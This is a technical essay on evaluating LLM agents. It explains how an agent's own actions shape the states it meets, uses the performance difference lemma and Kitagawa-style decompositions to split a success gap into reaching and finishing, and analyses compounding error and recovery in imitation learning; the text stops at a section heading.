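# How an agent's own actions change the states it is tested on, and what this does to measured capability

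## Why two agents given the same task do not face the same test

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by issuing a command, reading the result, and deciding on the next command. Such agents search the web, edit software, book flights and operate simulated households. Researchers usually measure an agent's capability by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Unlike in an ordinary exam, the agent's own actions help determine what it sees next, so two agents that start the same task can be working on quite different problems a few steps later. This makes it harder to explain why one agent scores higher than another, especially when the two are versions of the same model trained by different methods.

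### Question sets and agent tasks

Researchers tested earlier language models mainly with single-turn evaluations, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. A benchmark of this type gives every model the same fixed list of questions, and a wrong answer to one question does not change the next. When two models' answers to a question differ, the models have therefore responded differently to the same input.

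Agent tasks do not have this property. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a compact statement of the loop. Write $h_{t-1}$ for the history before step $t$, that is, the task description plus all earlier actions and their results. Then

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim K(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad h_t = (h_{t-1}, a_t, x_t).$$

The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a rule $\pi$ that depends on the history. The environment returns an observation $x_t$ according to its own rule $K$, which depends on the history and $a_t$. The agent reads the full history, now including $a_t$ and $x_t$, before choosing $a_{t+1}$. Because $K$ depends on $a_t$, a different action at step $t$ can produce a different input at step $t+1$. For example, a coding agent that runs its program straight away will next read an error message, while one that looks up the documentation will next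 read a web page.

The rule $\pi$ is the agent's policy. For the agents discussed here, it is usually a language model with fixed decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Training changes the policy, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved along the way. Developers commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations. They may then continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks itself and earns a reward for attempts that go well. The first stage produces an SFT checkpoint and the second an RL checkpoint. A rollout, also called an episode or a trial, is one complete run of an agent on a task.

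### One household task, two rollouts

Researchers often study such agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household rooms. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (*ALFWorld*, 2020) built it by joining a text-game engine to scenes from an existing collection of visual household tasks. The agent reads a short description of a room and a goal, and types commands such as "go to", "open", "take" or "heat". The simulator returns a sentence describing the result, or "Nothing happens" if the command failed. One of the six task types is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it has to open a fridge to learn what is inside. Shridhar and colleagues provided 3,553 training tasks and two test sets, one with 140 tasks in rooms that also occur in training and one with 134 tasks in rooms that do not. In their training runs, an episode ended after at most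 50 actions.

*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) illustrates the effect with two checkpoints given the same household task. One arrives at the wrong cabinet with raw beef, while the other has already cooked the beef and placed it on the table. The picture is a schematic, not a log of an actual run. In an ALFWorld version with invented details, the goal is to put hot beef on the table, the beef starts in the fridge, and the limit is 50 actions.

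Both checkpoints start by going to the fridge, opening it and taking the beef. They diverge at the fourth action. The RL checkpoint goes to the microwave, heats the beef, goes to the table and puts the beef down, completing the task with its seventh action. The SFT checkpoint goes to a cabinet, opens it and puts the raw beef inside. To succeed from there, it would have to recognize the mistake and take five more actions: take the beef out, go to the microwave, heat the beef, go to the table and put the beef down. The RL checkpoint needed only one more action at that point, so the two seventh actions are responses to different problems.

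The most visible difference is in the environment, where the beef is raw in one kitchen and hot in the other. The history and the remaining budget also differ, and they matter even when the kitchens look alike. Suppose the SFT checkpoint recovers, takes the beef out of the cabinet and carries it to the microwave. Apart from an open cabinet door, its kitchen is now the same as the RL checkpoint's was on reaching the microwave. But the SFT checkpoint took eight actions to get there instead of four, so it has 42 left instead of 46. Its history also contains the detour's four commands and four replies, which are part of its input for every later decision.

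A description of the agent's situation therefore has to include more than its surroundings. Liu and Qian define the state as the task, the condition of the environment, the visible history and the remaining budget, which together are everything the rest of the episode depends on. The checkpoint takes only the visible history as input. An evaluator who can reset the simulator and replay the commands also has access to the condition of the environment, including things the agent has not found yet.

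Two runs of the same checkpoint can also split in this way. Model outputs vary from run to run, which is why Anthropic recommends several trials per task. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input when it runs on different serving software. In a task of many steps, a small divergence at one decision can change the next observation and everything after it. Some of the difference between any two rollouts is therefore due to chance, and a comparison of checkpoints has to allow for it.

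### Closed-loop and open-loop evaluation

In closed-loop evaluation, the agent's actions take effect and determine its later inputs. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a typical closed-loop harness (the software that connects a model to its environment). The model issues one action, and the simulator checks whether it is possible in the current state, applies its effect if it is, and returns the outcome. The next request to the model contains the 16 most recent actions and their outcomes. The run ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches 100 steps.

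In open-loop evaluation, the model answers on recorded states, and its answer is scored but does not affect the next input. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind with 65,228 frozen records, most of them decision points from simulated tasks, including ALFWorld tasks. When the recorded observations for a simulated state are enough to plan a route to the goal, a program finds all the shortest plans, and the first action of any of them counts as correct. When the agent would still have to explore, the correct actions are those that reveal places it has not yet seen. Every model can therefore be tested on the same states, as with a fixed question set. But no language model took part in producing the simulated rollouts, so the tested model did not bring about the states in them. If a model would have left the beef in the cabinet, the benchmark may not contain a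 kitchen with beef in the cabinet.

The word "open-loop" has other uses. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to an agent that fixes its entire sequence of actions from the first observation and ignores whatever happens afterwards. Such an agent can still be tested live, though it tends to do badly where it has to search. When Shridhar and colleagues removed all visual and textual feedback from an agent in the visual version of ALFWorld, it completed none of the test tasks. Here, "open-loop" describes how a model is tested, and the model may be able to react well to feedback even though the test gives it none.

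### What "identical tasks" holds equal

Papers that compare two checkpoints often state that both ran on identical tasks, which is a useful control. Zhu and colleagues say an evaluator should fix or match the prompts, the planning scheme, the handling of memory and tools, the environment, the grader and the budget before treating a difference in scores as a difference between models. In the kitchen example, both checkpoints would get the same room, the same goal sentence, the beef in the same fridge and the same limit of 50 actions. Both would start in the same state, and the room would respond to their actions by the same rules.

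Zhu and colleagues ask for matched external conditions, "not identical trajectories", so the states that agents reach later can still differ. In a simulator such as ALFWorld, replaying commands can show that the environment does not cause this divergence. Liu and Qian reset tasks and replayed the commands that a checkpoint had issued earlier, and the environment reproduced the recorded observations in all 230 replays. When the environment is this consistent, two rollouts of the same task diverge only if their commands differ.

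For many purposes, it is fair to grade one checkpoint on a kitchen with cooked beef and the other on a kitchen with raw beef. Walking to the microwave instead of the cabinet is part of being good at the task, and whoever deploys an agent will have to deal with the situations it creates. An evaluator could make the situations match by giving both checkpoints the same recorded states, but that would be an open-loop test, which leaves out the agent's influence on its own later inputs. Zhu and colleagues make this point about both static benchmarks and supplied histories, which can probe abilities that an agent needs, such as planning or choosing a tool, but do not by themselves measure how the agent's actions alter what it later observes.

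The usual summary of a closed-loop test is endpoint success, the share of all started episodes that end with the task done. Success depends on the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Because every started episode counts, an episode in which the beef stays in the cabinet until the budget runs out is a failure, and so is one in which the agent heats the beef correctly but puts it on the wrong table. Endpoint success records both as zero, although the first agent never came close to finishing and the second failed at the last step.

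### Shifts that the agent causes and shifts from outside

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the inputs a model meets differ, in kind or frequency, from those in a reference set, usually its training data. Most discussions of agents concern shifts that the agent itself does not cause. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent fine-tuned on one airline's website that must then book on another's, where the seat selection and payment steps differ. It also mentions a diagnostic agent that is trained on data from young men but has elderly women as patients.

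*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such changes by which of five parts of the interaction they affect: the initial states, how the agent observes the environment, how its chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. In the kitchen, the beef might start in a drawer, the descriptions might leave out objects, the command "go to microwave" might sometimes lead to the sink, heating might take two commands instead of one, or the task might count as done only if the beef is on a plate. An experimenter can make any of these changes without changing the agent.

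Beef in the wrong cabinet fits none of these categories, because the room, its rules and the goal have not changed. The SFT checkpoint meets an unusual state because its own actions produced it. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term "distributional shift" for cases in which one of the five parts changes, and exclude differences that arise from an ordinary change of policy. They note that other authors use the term more widely, for instance when a learned policy visits situations that its training data hardly cover, even though the environment behaves as before. One can call the kitchen case a self-caused shift in this wider sense. In a simulator, an experimenter can easily identify the cause by swapping either the agent or the room and keeping the other fixed. Any change in the visited states then comes from whichever was swapped.

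An evaluator can impose the same external shift on two checkpoints. ALFWorld's 134 tasks in new rooms do this, since an SFT and an RL checkpoint both start in the same unfamiliar kitchen. No choice of tasks can equalize a self-caused shift, because it arises from the agent's own actions during the rollout, in familiar rooms as much as in new ones. Both kinds of shift can occur in one task. When the booking agent opens an unfamiliar airline's site, the new layout is an external shift. If the agent then clicks through to the wrong fare and has to find its way back, that shift is self-caused.

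Liu and Qian call this dependence of the test's inputs on the tested policy the "endogenous state problem", where endogenous means produced from within. Its consequences depend on what someone wants to learn from a score. Zhu and colleagues imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark under a shared setup. If the gap is larger than chance variation would explain, endpoint success shows which model succeeds more often under those conditions. A separate question is whether it does so because it gets into good situations more frequently, because it acts better once it is in them, or both.

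## How to express the difference between two agents in terms of the states they visit

To separate these explanations, we need one quantity for which states an agent visits and another for how well it does from those states. Reinforcement-learning theory has standard definitions of both, and the performance difference lemma relates them exactly to the gap between two agents' success rates.

### State distribution, continuation value and expected success

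Write $s_0$ for the state in which an episode starts, $s_t$ for the state after $t$ actions, and $H$ for the limit on actions, which was 50 in the kitchen example. If an episode ends early, count it as staying in its last state until step $H$. The state distribution of a policy $\pi$ after $t$ actions is

$$d_t^{\pi}(s)=\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

the proportion of runs in which $\pi$ would be in state $s$ at that point if an evaluator ran it a very large number of times. Before the first action, this distribution depends only on the choice of tasks. It is then the same for any two agents, and $d_0(s)$ needs no superscript. If the two kitchen checkpoints always share their first three actions, their state distributions separate only at the fourth.

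The continuation value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that $\pi$ completes the task when it takes over at state $s$. As Liu and Qian note, it depends only on the state and the model that continues. Which agent produced the state does not matter, because $s$ already includes everything that agent left behind. With the raw beef in the cabinet and 44 actions left, the value might be 0.2 if the SFT checkpoint continues and 0.8 if the RL checkpoint does.

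Expected success $J(\pi)$ is the probability that a run of $\pi$ from the start of a task ends with the task done. Endpoint success is an estimate of $J(\pi)$ from a limited number of runs. For every $t$,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_0(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_s d_t^{\pi}(s)\,V^{\pi}(s).$$

The second equality holds because each run is in exactly one state after $t$ actions, and $V^{\pi}$ gives the agent's chance of success from that state. So for any $t$, the success rate is an average of $V^{\pi}$ over states, weighted by how likely the agent is to be in each state after $t$ actions. Replacing the agent generally changes both the weights and the values.

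### The performance difference lemma

Two agents' success rates on the same tasks differ because of the actions they choose, so it helps to value each action separately. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability of success if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ makes all later decisions. The advantage of the action is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),$$

the amount by which it raises or lowers the chance of success compared with letting $\pi$ choose.

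In the kitchen example, with invented numbers, the SFT checkpoint holding the raw beef goes to the microwave 40% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those runs. It goes to the cabinet the other 60% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those runs. Its continuation value before the choice is $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.2=0.40$, so going to the microwave has an advantage of +0.30 and going to the cabinet has an advantage of −0.20. The average advantage over the SFT checkpoint's own choices is zero, as it is for any policy measured against itself. An RL checkpoint that always goes to the microwave has an average advantage of +0.30 at this state, even if it would do no better than the SFT checkpoint afterwards.

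The lemma adds up such advantages over a whole run. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for tasks of unlimited length in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Agents usually have a fixed limit on actions, and the literature contains many versions for that case, among them one in *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023). When the only reward is success at the end, the finite-horizon lemma reads

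$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi'}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

To prove it, let $\pi'$ act and keep track of $V^{\pi}$, the chance of success if $\pi$ were to take over at that moment. At the start, this chance averages $J(\pi)$, because $\pi$ would do the whole task. After the last action nothing remains to be done, so $V^{\pi}(s_H)$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and its average is $J(\pi')$. The gap between the two agents is therefore the total change in $V^{\pi}$ over the run:

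$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[V^{\pi}(s_H)-V^{\pi}(s_0)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})-V^{\pi}(s_t)\right].$$

The intermediate values in the sum cancel, so only the last and the first remain. The average change at each step is also an average advantage. If $\pi'$ takes action $a$ in state $s_t$, the average of $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ over the environment's possible responses is $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)$, because $\pi$ would make every decision from $s_{t+1}$ on. Subtracting $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ gives $A^{\pi}(s_t,a)$. Averaging over the states that $\pi'$ reaches and the actions it takes there gives the lemma.

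The discounted proof follows the same steps but must handle a run that never ends. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) first stops the sum at a step $m$, which leaves a term in $V^{\pi}(s_{m+1})$ multiplied by $\gamma^{m+1}$. Here $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward at each further step, so the leftover term vanishes as $m$ grows. With a limit of $H$ actions, the leftover term is the outcome of the episode.

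### Whose states the lemma averages over

The average is over the states $\pi'$ visits and the actions it takes there, but it values each action by how well $\pi$ would do if it continued from that point. For the gain of an RL checkpoint over an SFT checkpoint, this means following the RL checkpoint through its own runs and measuring how much each action changes the SFT checkpoint's chance of success if it took over.

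It would often be more convenient to follow the SFT checkpoint through its runs and ask what the RL checkpoint would have done at each step. Kakade and Langford call the resulting average the policy advantage. It predicts the change in success well when the policy changes very little, because the two agents still visit nearly the same states. When the policy changes a lot, it can be far off, which they call "measure mismatch". Suppose an agent enters a certain room in 1% of its runs, and a better action there would raise its chance of success by 50 points. Averaged over all of this agent's runs, the gain is half a point. For a new agent that enters the room in every run, the gain is 50 points, 100 times as large, because it visits the room 100 times as often. Kakade and Langford's bound on how far a policy can fall short of an optimal one contains the largest such ratio of visits over all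 states.

Since the weights depend on only one of the two policies, they stay the same when the other changes. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses this to compare a fixed benchmark policy with a learner whose policy changes between episodes. An evaluator could likewise compare a series of SFT checkpoints with one RL checkpoint on the RL checkpoint's states. However, each SFT checkpoint's advantages depend on how it would finish from those states, so it would have to continue from states it did not produce. AggreVaTe, a training method by Ross and Bagnell, collects this type of data. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, the method tries an action at a random step of a run and records how well an expert then completes the task. After an initial round on the expert's own runs, it does this at states the learner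 visits.

Either agent can be $\pi$. Swapping the SFT and RL checkpoints in the lemma gives the same gap with the opposite sign. The average is then over the states the SFT checkpoint visits, and the value of each action is based on the results expected if the RL checkpoint continues from there. Both versions are exact, but they may divide the gap differently among the steps of the task.

### A task with two rooms

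A small example shows how the lemma separates reaching from finishing. An agent starts at a door, and its first decision takes it into one of two rooms, where it then tries to finish the task. Agent P reaches the easy room in 80% of its runs. It finishes 50% of its runs there and 20% in the hard room. Agent Q reaches the easy room in only 40% of its runs, but finishes 60% there and 30% in the hard room. Their success rates are

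$$J(P)=0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.2=0.44,\qquad J(Q)=0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.3=0.42.$$

Q's success rate is ten points higher in each room but lower overall, because more of its runs are in the room where both agents do badly.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compared early reports from China and Italy on the share of confirmed cases that ended in death. Italy's share was lower in every age group but higher overall. Most Chinese cases were in people aged 30 to 59, and most Italian cases were in people aged 60 or over, who were more likely to die in either country. The age groups correspond to the rooms, and the countries to the agents.

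If P is $\pi$ and Q is $\pi'$, the lemma has one term for the choice of room and one for finishing. If Q chose the room and P finished, the success rate would be $0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.2=0.32$, 12 points below P's 44%. Letting Q finish as well adds ten points in either room and brings the rate to 42%. The difference between Q and P is therefore −2 points, made up of −12 for the choice of room and +10 for finishing.

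Demographers have long made this kind of calculation. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa split the difference between two populations' rates, such as their death rates, into two parts (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025, *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*). One part comes from differences in the populations' make-up, such as their age distributions, and the other from differences in the rates within each age group.

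### When the split depends on the order

The calculation replaced P's choice of room first and P's finishing second. Reversing the order gives the same two parts here, because Q's lead in finishing is ten points in both rooms, so its average lead does not depend on how often each room comes up. If Q finishes in the rooms that P reaches, success rises from 44% to 54% (+10), and if Q also chooses the room, success falls to 42% (−12).

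Now give Q finishing rates of 90% in the easy room and 20% in the hard one, and leave everything else as it was. Q succeeds in $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.2=48\%$ of its runs and is four points ahead of P. For the intermediate cases, write $J(W,R)$ for the success rate when agent $W$ chooses the room and agent $R$ finishes. In general, with $\tau$ for the point at which $R$ takes over from $W$,

$$J(W,R)=\sum_s d_{\tau}^{W}(s)\,V^{R}(s).$$

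Liu and Qian use this notation for checkpoints that take over from one another. In the two rooms, it gives four success rates for each version of Q:

| Chooses the room | Finishes | Q finishes 60% / 30% | Q finishes 90% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 44% | 44% |
| Q | P | 32% | 32% |
| P | Q | 54% | 76% |
| Q | Q | 42% | 48% |

In the last column, the two orders give different results. Replacing P's choice of room with Q's first takes the rate from 44% to 32%, and then replacing the finishing takes it to 48%, so reaching contributes −12 points and finishing +16. Replacing the finishing first takes the rate from 44% to 76% and then to 48%, so finishing contributes +32 and reaching −28. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to +4. They differ because Q is better at finishing only in the easy room, which P reaches twice as often, so Q's finishing adds more points when P chooses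 the room.

The difference between the two splits is the interaction:

$$I=\left[J(Q,Q)-J(Q,P)\right]-\left[J(P,Q)-J(P,P)\right]=16-32=-16\text{ points}.$$

Subtracting the two reaching terms gives the same figure, $-28-(-12)=-16$. The interaction can also be computed room by room, using VanderWeele's formula, which appears in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. The formula multiplies the change in how often each intermediate situation occurs by the size of the effect in that situation, and adds up the products. Q enters the easy room 40 points less often and has a 40-point lead there, which gives $-0.4\times0.4=-0.16$. It enters the hard room more often but has no lead there, so that room adds nothing. In the original example the same sum is zero. The interaction can also be positive, as it was in Liu and Qian's SFT and RL comparisons.

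When a gap includes an interaction, an evaluator can pick one order and state it, or list the interaction separately, as in −12 for reaching, +32 for finishing and −16 for the interaction. An evaluator can also average the two orders, which gives −20 for reaching and +24 for finishing. Kitagawa developed both a version with a separate interaction and a version with averages. Averaging assigns half of the interaction to each part, but nothing in the agents' behaviour requires an equal split.

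Listing the interaction separately keeps information that the other methods lose. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, object that statisticians often treat such terms as a nuisance, although they can be clinically important. The interaction can even be the whole effect. Von Kügelgen and colleagues repeat Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them, where neither the drug nor the proteins work without the other. In the same way, a booking agent that never finds the payment page and could not fill it in gains nothing from better navigation or better form-filling alone. If training supplies both, success can go from 0 to 100%, and the whole gain counts as either reaching or finishing, depending on which change is counted first.

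### Why endpoint scores do not attribute a gain

Liu and Qian conclude from this algebra that a comparison of endpoint scores cannot show where an RL checkpoint's gain comes from. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The endpoint success of a checkpoint is an average of its own continuation values over its own states. For the two checkpoints, these averages are $J(\mathrm{SFT},\mathrm{SFT})$ and $J(\mathrm{RL},\mathrm{RL})$.
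2. The checkpoints can differ in the states they reach and also in how well they continue from a given state.
3. To say how much of the gain comes from reaching, one has to compare cases that differ only in who does the reaching, and likewise for finishing. Such comparisons involve $J(\mathrm{RL},\mathrm{SFT})$ or $J(\mathrm{SFT},\mathrm{RL})$.
4. The two endpoint scores do not determine these crossed rates.
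5. Endpoint scores alone therefore do not determine how much of the gain comes from reaching and how much from finishing.

The fourth step matters most, as two more agents in the same rooms illustrate. Agent M always enters the easy room and finishes at P's rates, so it succeeds in 50% of its runs. Agent N chooses rooms exactly as P does but finishes 55% of the time in the easy room and 30% in the hard one, which also comes to 50%. Both beat P by six percentage points, but M does so only by reaching the easy room more often, while N does so only by finishing more often in each room. An evaluator who knows only the scores, 44% and 50%, can't tell which of these changes produced the gain.

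If the logs show which room each run entered and whether it succeeded there, an evaluator can work out all four entries in the table without having one agent take over from another. This works in the example because a room is the complete state and both agents enter both rooms. Neither condition is likely to hold for language-model agents. As in the kitchen, two runs in the "same" room can be in different states, so a lower finishing rate in one agent's log may mean only that this agent tends to arrive late. If an agent never enters a room, its finishing rate there can't be calculated from its log.

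The COVID-19 analysis by von Kügelgen and colleagues has a similar weakness. They had to assume that no hidden factor influenced both the outcome and a patient's age group or country, and they warn that differences in testing may make the countries' reported rates incomparable. An evaluator can therefore use detailed logs to support an attribution, but would have to check the assumptions about the states on which the attribution depends.

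### What endpoint success does establish

Endpoint success remains a valid way to compare whole agents. When the starting tasks, budget and grader are matched, any gap beyond chance is an effect of replacing one agent with the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for countries the total causal effect. They consider it the principled measure of overall influence, but point out that it doesn't explain why a difference exists. The causal claim is better supported for agents than for countries, because an evaluator decides which agent runs on which task, whereas nobody assigns patients to countries. The main practical difficulty is the number of runs needed. If runs are independent, a measured gap of 44% against 42% would need about 4,700 runs of each agent before a 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

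P owes its lead to easier conditions, but it got to the easy room through its own decisions, which are as much a part of the task as the walk to the microwave was in the kitchen. A test that put both agents in the same rooms would leave those decisions out. A company that picked Q because it is better in every room would complete two fewer tasks in every hundred. Patients' ages are different because a government cannot change how old its population is, so it has good reason to factor age out when it judges its own response to the disease.

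Whether to include the route in the comparison depends on what the comparison is for. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got a place. Women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and once researchers controlled for department, they found a small bias in favour of women. Controlling for department was reasonable for judging whether the university discriminated, but someone who only wanted to know what proportion of each group got in would have used the overall rates. A buyer choosing one agent is in the second position, so endpoint success is the right number to use.

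A developer who wants to improve P does need an attribution, to know whether to work on how P chooses rooms or on what it does inside them. The developer could also let P choose the room and Q finish, an option that appears in the table but not in the endpoint scores. This combination succeeds in 54% of runs in the original example, more than either agent alone, and in 76% with the changed finishing rates.

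An attribution can also show a change that is not visible in the total. Between early March and late May 2020, Italy's overall fatality rate stayed above China's, and the gap grew from 2.2 to 11.4 percentage points. von Kügelgen and colleagues found that the part due to patients' ages stayed between 3 and 3.5 points throughout. The part due to the rates within age groups at first lowered Italy's rate relative to China's, but began to raise it in mid-March, about when observers reported that hospitals in northern Italy were close to collapse. Successive checkpoints of an agent could likewise keep a steady lead over a baseline while the reason for the lead changed.

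### Other starting states

$J$ is an average over the starting states in $d_0$, so changing the starting states can change how agents rank. In the original example, P leads by two points when runs begin at the door. If every run began inside a room, P's better choice of room would no longer count, and Q would lead by ten points whichever room it was. Scores from complete runs are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will take over half-finished work from a person or another program, and vice versa.

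Kakade and Langford point to the same difficulty in training. In theory, some policy is best from every state, so an agent that had learned it would still act optimally if its starting state changed. But a training method searches only a restricted class of policies, and the policy in that class that does best from one set of starting states may do poorly from another.

P scores 44% and Q scores 42%. With enough runs to rule out chance, an evaluator can conclude that P completes more tasks of this kind than Q when both start at the door with this budget. The scores do not show that P is better at finishing or that it would do better if it took over partway through, and in this example neither is true.

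## How small errors grow when they change later states

In the two-room task, a single early decision separated the agents. In a task of 50 or 100 steps, a wrong decision at any step can put the agent in a state where the next decision is harder. Researchers call this compounding error and have studied it most closely in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, as an SFT checkpoint does. How much a small error rate lowers performance depends largely on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

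### The quadratic bound

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses a car in a video game to explain the problem. A person drives around the track while a program records the screen images and steering angles. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the steering angle from the image. Occasionally the policy steers differently from the person, so the car leaves the middle of the road and the next image looks unlike most of the training images. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take the car to the edge of the road and then off it.

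Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode and $\pi^*$ the expert's policy. The learner's error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's own runs. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it is on it, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. Then

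$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

If the inputs did not depend on earlier answers, $T$ decisions would produce $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. The second factor of $T$ arises because one mistake can cause mistakes at every later step.

Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so its known error rate applies. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of its error probabilities over all steps, which is $T\varepsilon$. Nothing is known about how it acts after a mistake, so the proof assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 at every later step where the expert's cost would have been 0. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$ at each step, and at most $T^2\varepsilon$ over all $T$ steps.

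Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gets the same bound from the performance difference lemma, with the expert as $\pi'$ and the learner as $\pi$. The advantage of the expert's action is then averaged over the expert's states, where $\varepsilon$ was defined, with the learner choosing every later action. This advantage is zero if the learner would have taken the same action, and otherwise at most $T$, because the rest of the run cannot be worth more than that. The expert and learner disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ on average over the $T$ steps, which gives $T\times T\times\varepsilon$. The advantage can come close to $T$ only if the learner does badly for the rest of the run after its own action, so the second factor of $T$ comes from the learner's failure to recover.

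Janson gives a task with three states in which the loss almost reaches this bound. The agent starts in the first state. The expert's first action leads to a second state, where it earns a reward of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of $T-1$. The other action leads to a third state with no reward. The learner takes this wrong action with probability $T\varepsilon$ and then stays in the third state. It makes no other mistakes on the expert's states, so its error rate averaged over the $T$ steps is exactly $\varepsilon$. It also acts differently from the expert in the third state, but these errors don't count towards $\varepsilon$ because the expert never goes there. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the learner goes wrong in 10% of its runs and loses 99 points in each of them, so its average loss is 9.9 points, compared with a bound of 10.

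The bound is smaller when success is scored once, at the end of each episode, instead of at every step. A run without mistakes gets the expert's result, and at most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of runs contain a mistake, so the learner's success rate can be at most $T\varepsilon$ below the expert's. The guarantee is still weak for long tasks. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, $T\varepsilon$ is 1, so a learner that agrees with the expert on 99% of the expert's states could in principle fail every run.

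### How much recovery changes

Real agents usually fall somewhere between instant recovery and none. A simple model shows how much this matters. An agent is either on course or off course. When it is on course, it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and goes off course. When it is off course, it gets back with probability $r$ at each step. If it starts on course, the expected number of steps that it spends off course is

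$$B=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+r}\left[T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon-r)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon-r)^T\right)}{\varepsilon+r}\right].$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Chance of recovery per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (undone at once) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 28.7 | 75.9 |
| 0% (never recovers) | 10.9 | 37.2 | 114.3 |

Suppose an agent that is on course has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. If it undoes each mistake at once, it averages about one bad step per run. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, a mistake lasts five steps on average, and the agent averages slightly fewer than five bad steps per run. If it never recovers, 63% of its runs contain a mistake, and those runs are off course for an average of 59 steps, so the average over all runs is about 37 bad steps.

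Recovery also changes how the damage grows with the length of the task. When the chance of recovery is 20%, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps roughly doubles the number of bad steps. Without recovery, the number triples at an error rate of 1%. At an error rate of 0.1%, it grows almost fourfold, from 4.9 to 18.8, as the quadratic bound suggests. The growth is smaller at 1% because so many runs are already off course by step 100 that fewer are left to go wrong.

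The row for a 1% chance of recovery matches an older example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training, the program is given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own last prediction. The formula for the expected number of mistakes is the same as $B$ with $r=\varepsilon$, because the program cannot detect its mistakes and returns to correct predictions only when a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

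Now suppose that a task counts as done if the agent is on course at the last of 100 steps. The agent that recovers at once succeeds in 99% of runs, the one with a 20% chance of recovery at each step in 95%, and the one that never recovers in 37%, although all three have the same error rate on the expert's states. Two checkpoints with equal accuracy on those states can therefore perform very differently when their own actions determine the states they face, because they differ in how well they recover from mistakes. The less accurate checkpoint can even be the better agent. A checkpoint that makes mistakes in 3% of its decisions, three times as often, but has a 50% chance of recovery at each step will spend about 5.6 of 100 steps off course, compared with 37 for the more accurate checkpoint that never recovers.

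A real agent's chance of recovery varies with its situation. In the kitchen example, the SFT checkpoint could still recover from putting the raw beef in the cabinet, but an agent that had forgotten which cabinet it used would have a harder time. The model also treats all off-course states as equally bad, although some might set the agent back only a step or two. Bagnell similarly says that the $T$ in the bound is best understood as the length of time over which one mistake can have consequences, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

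### Training on the learner's own states

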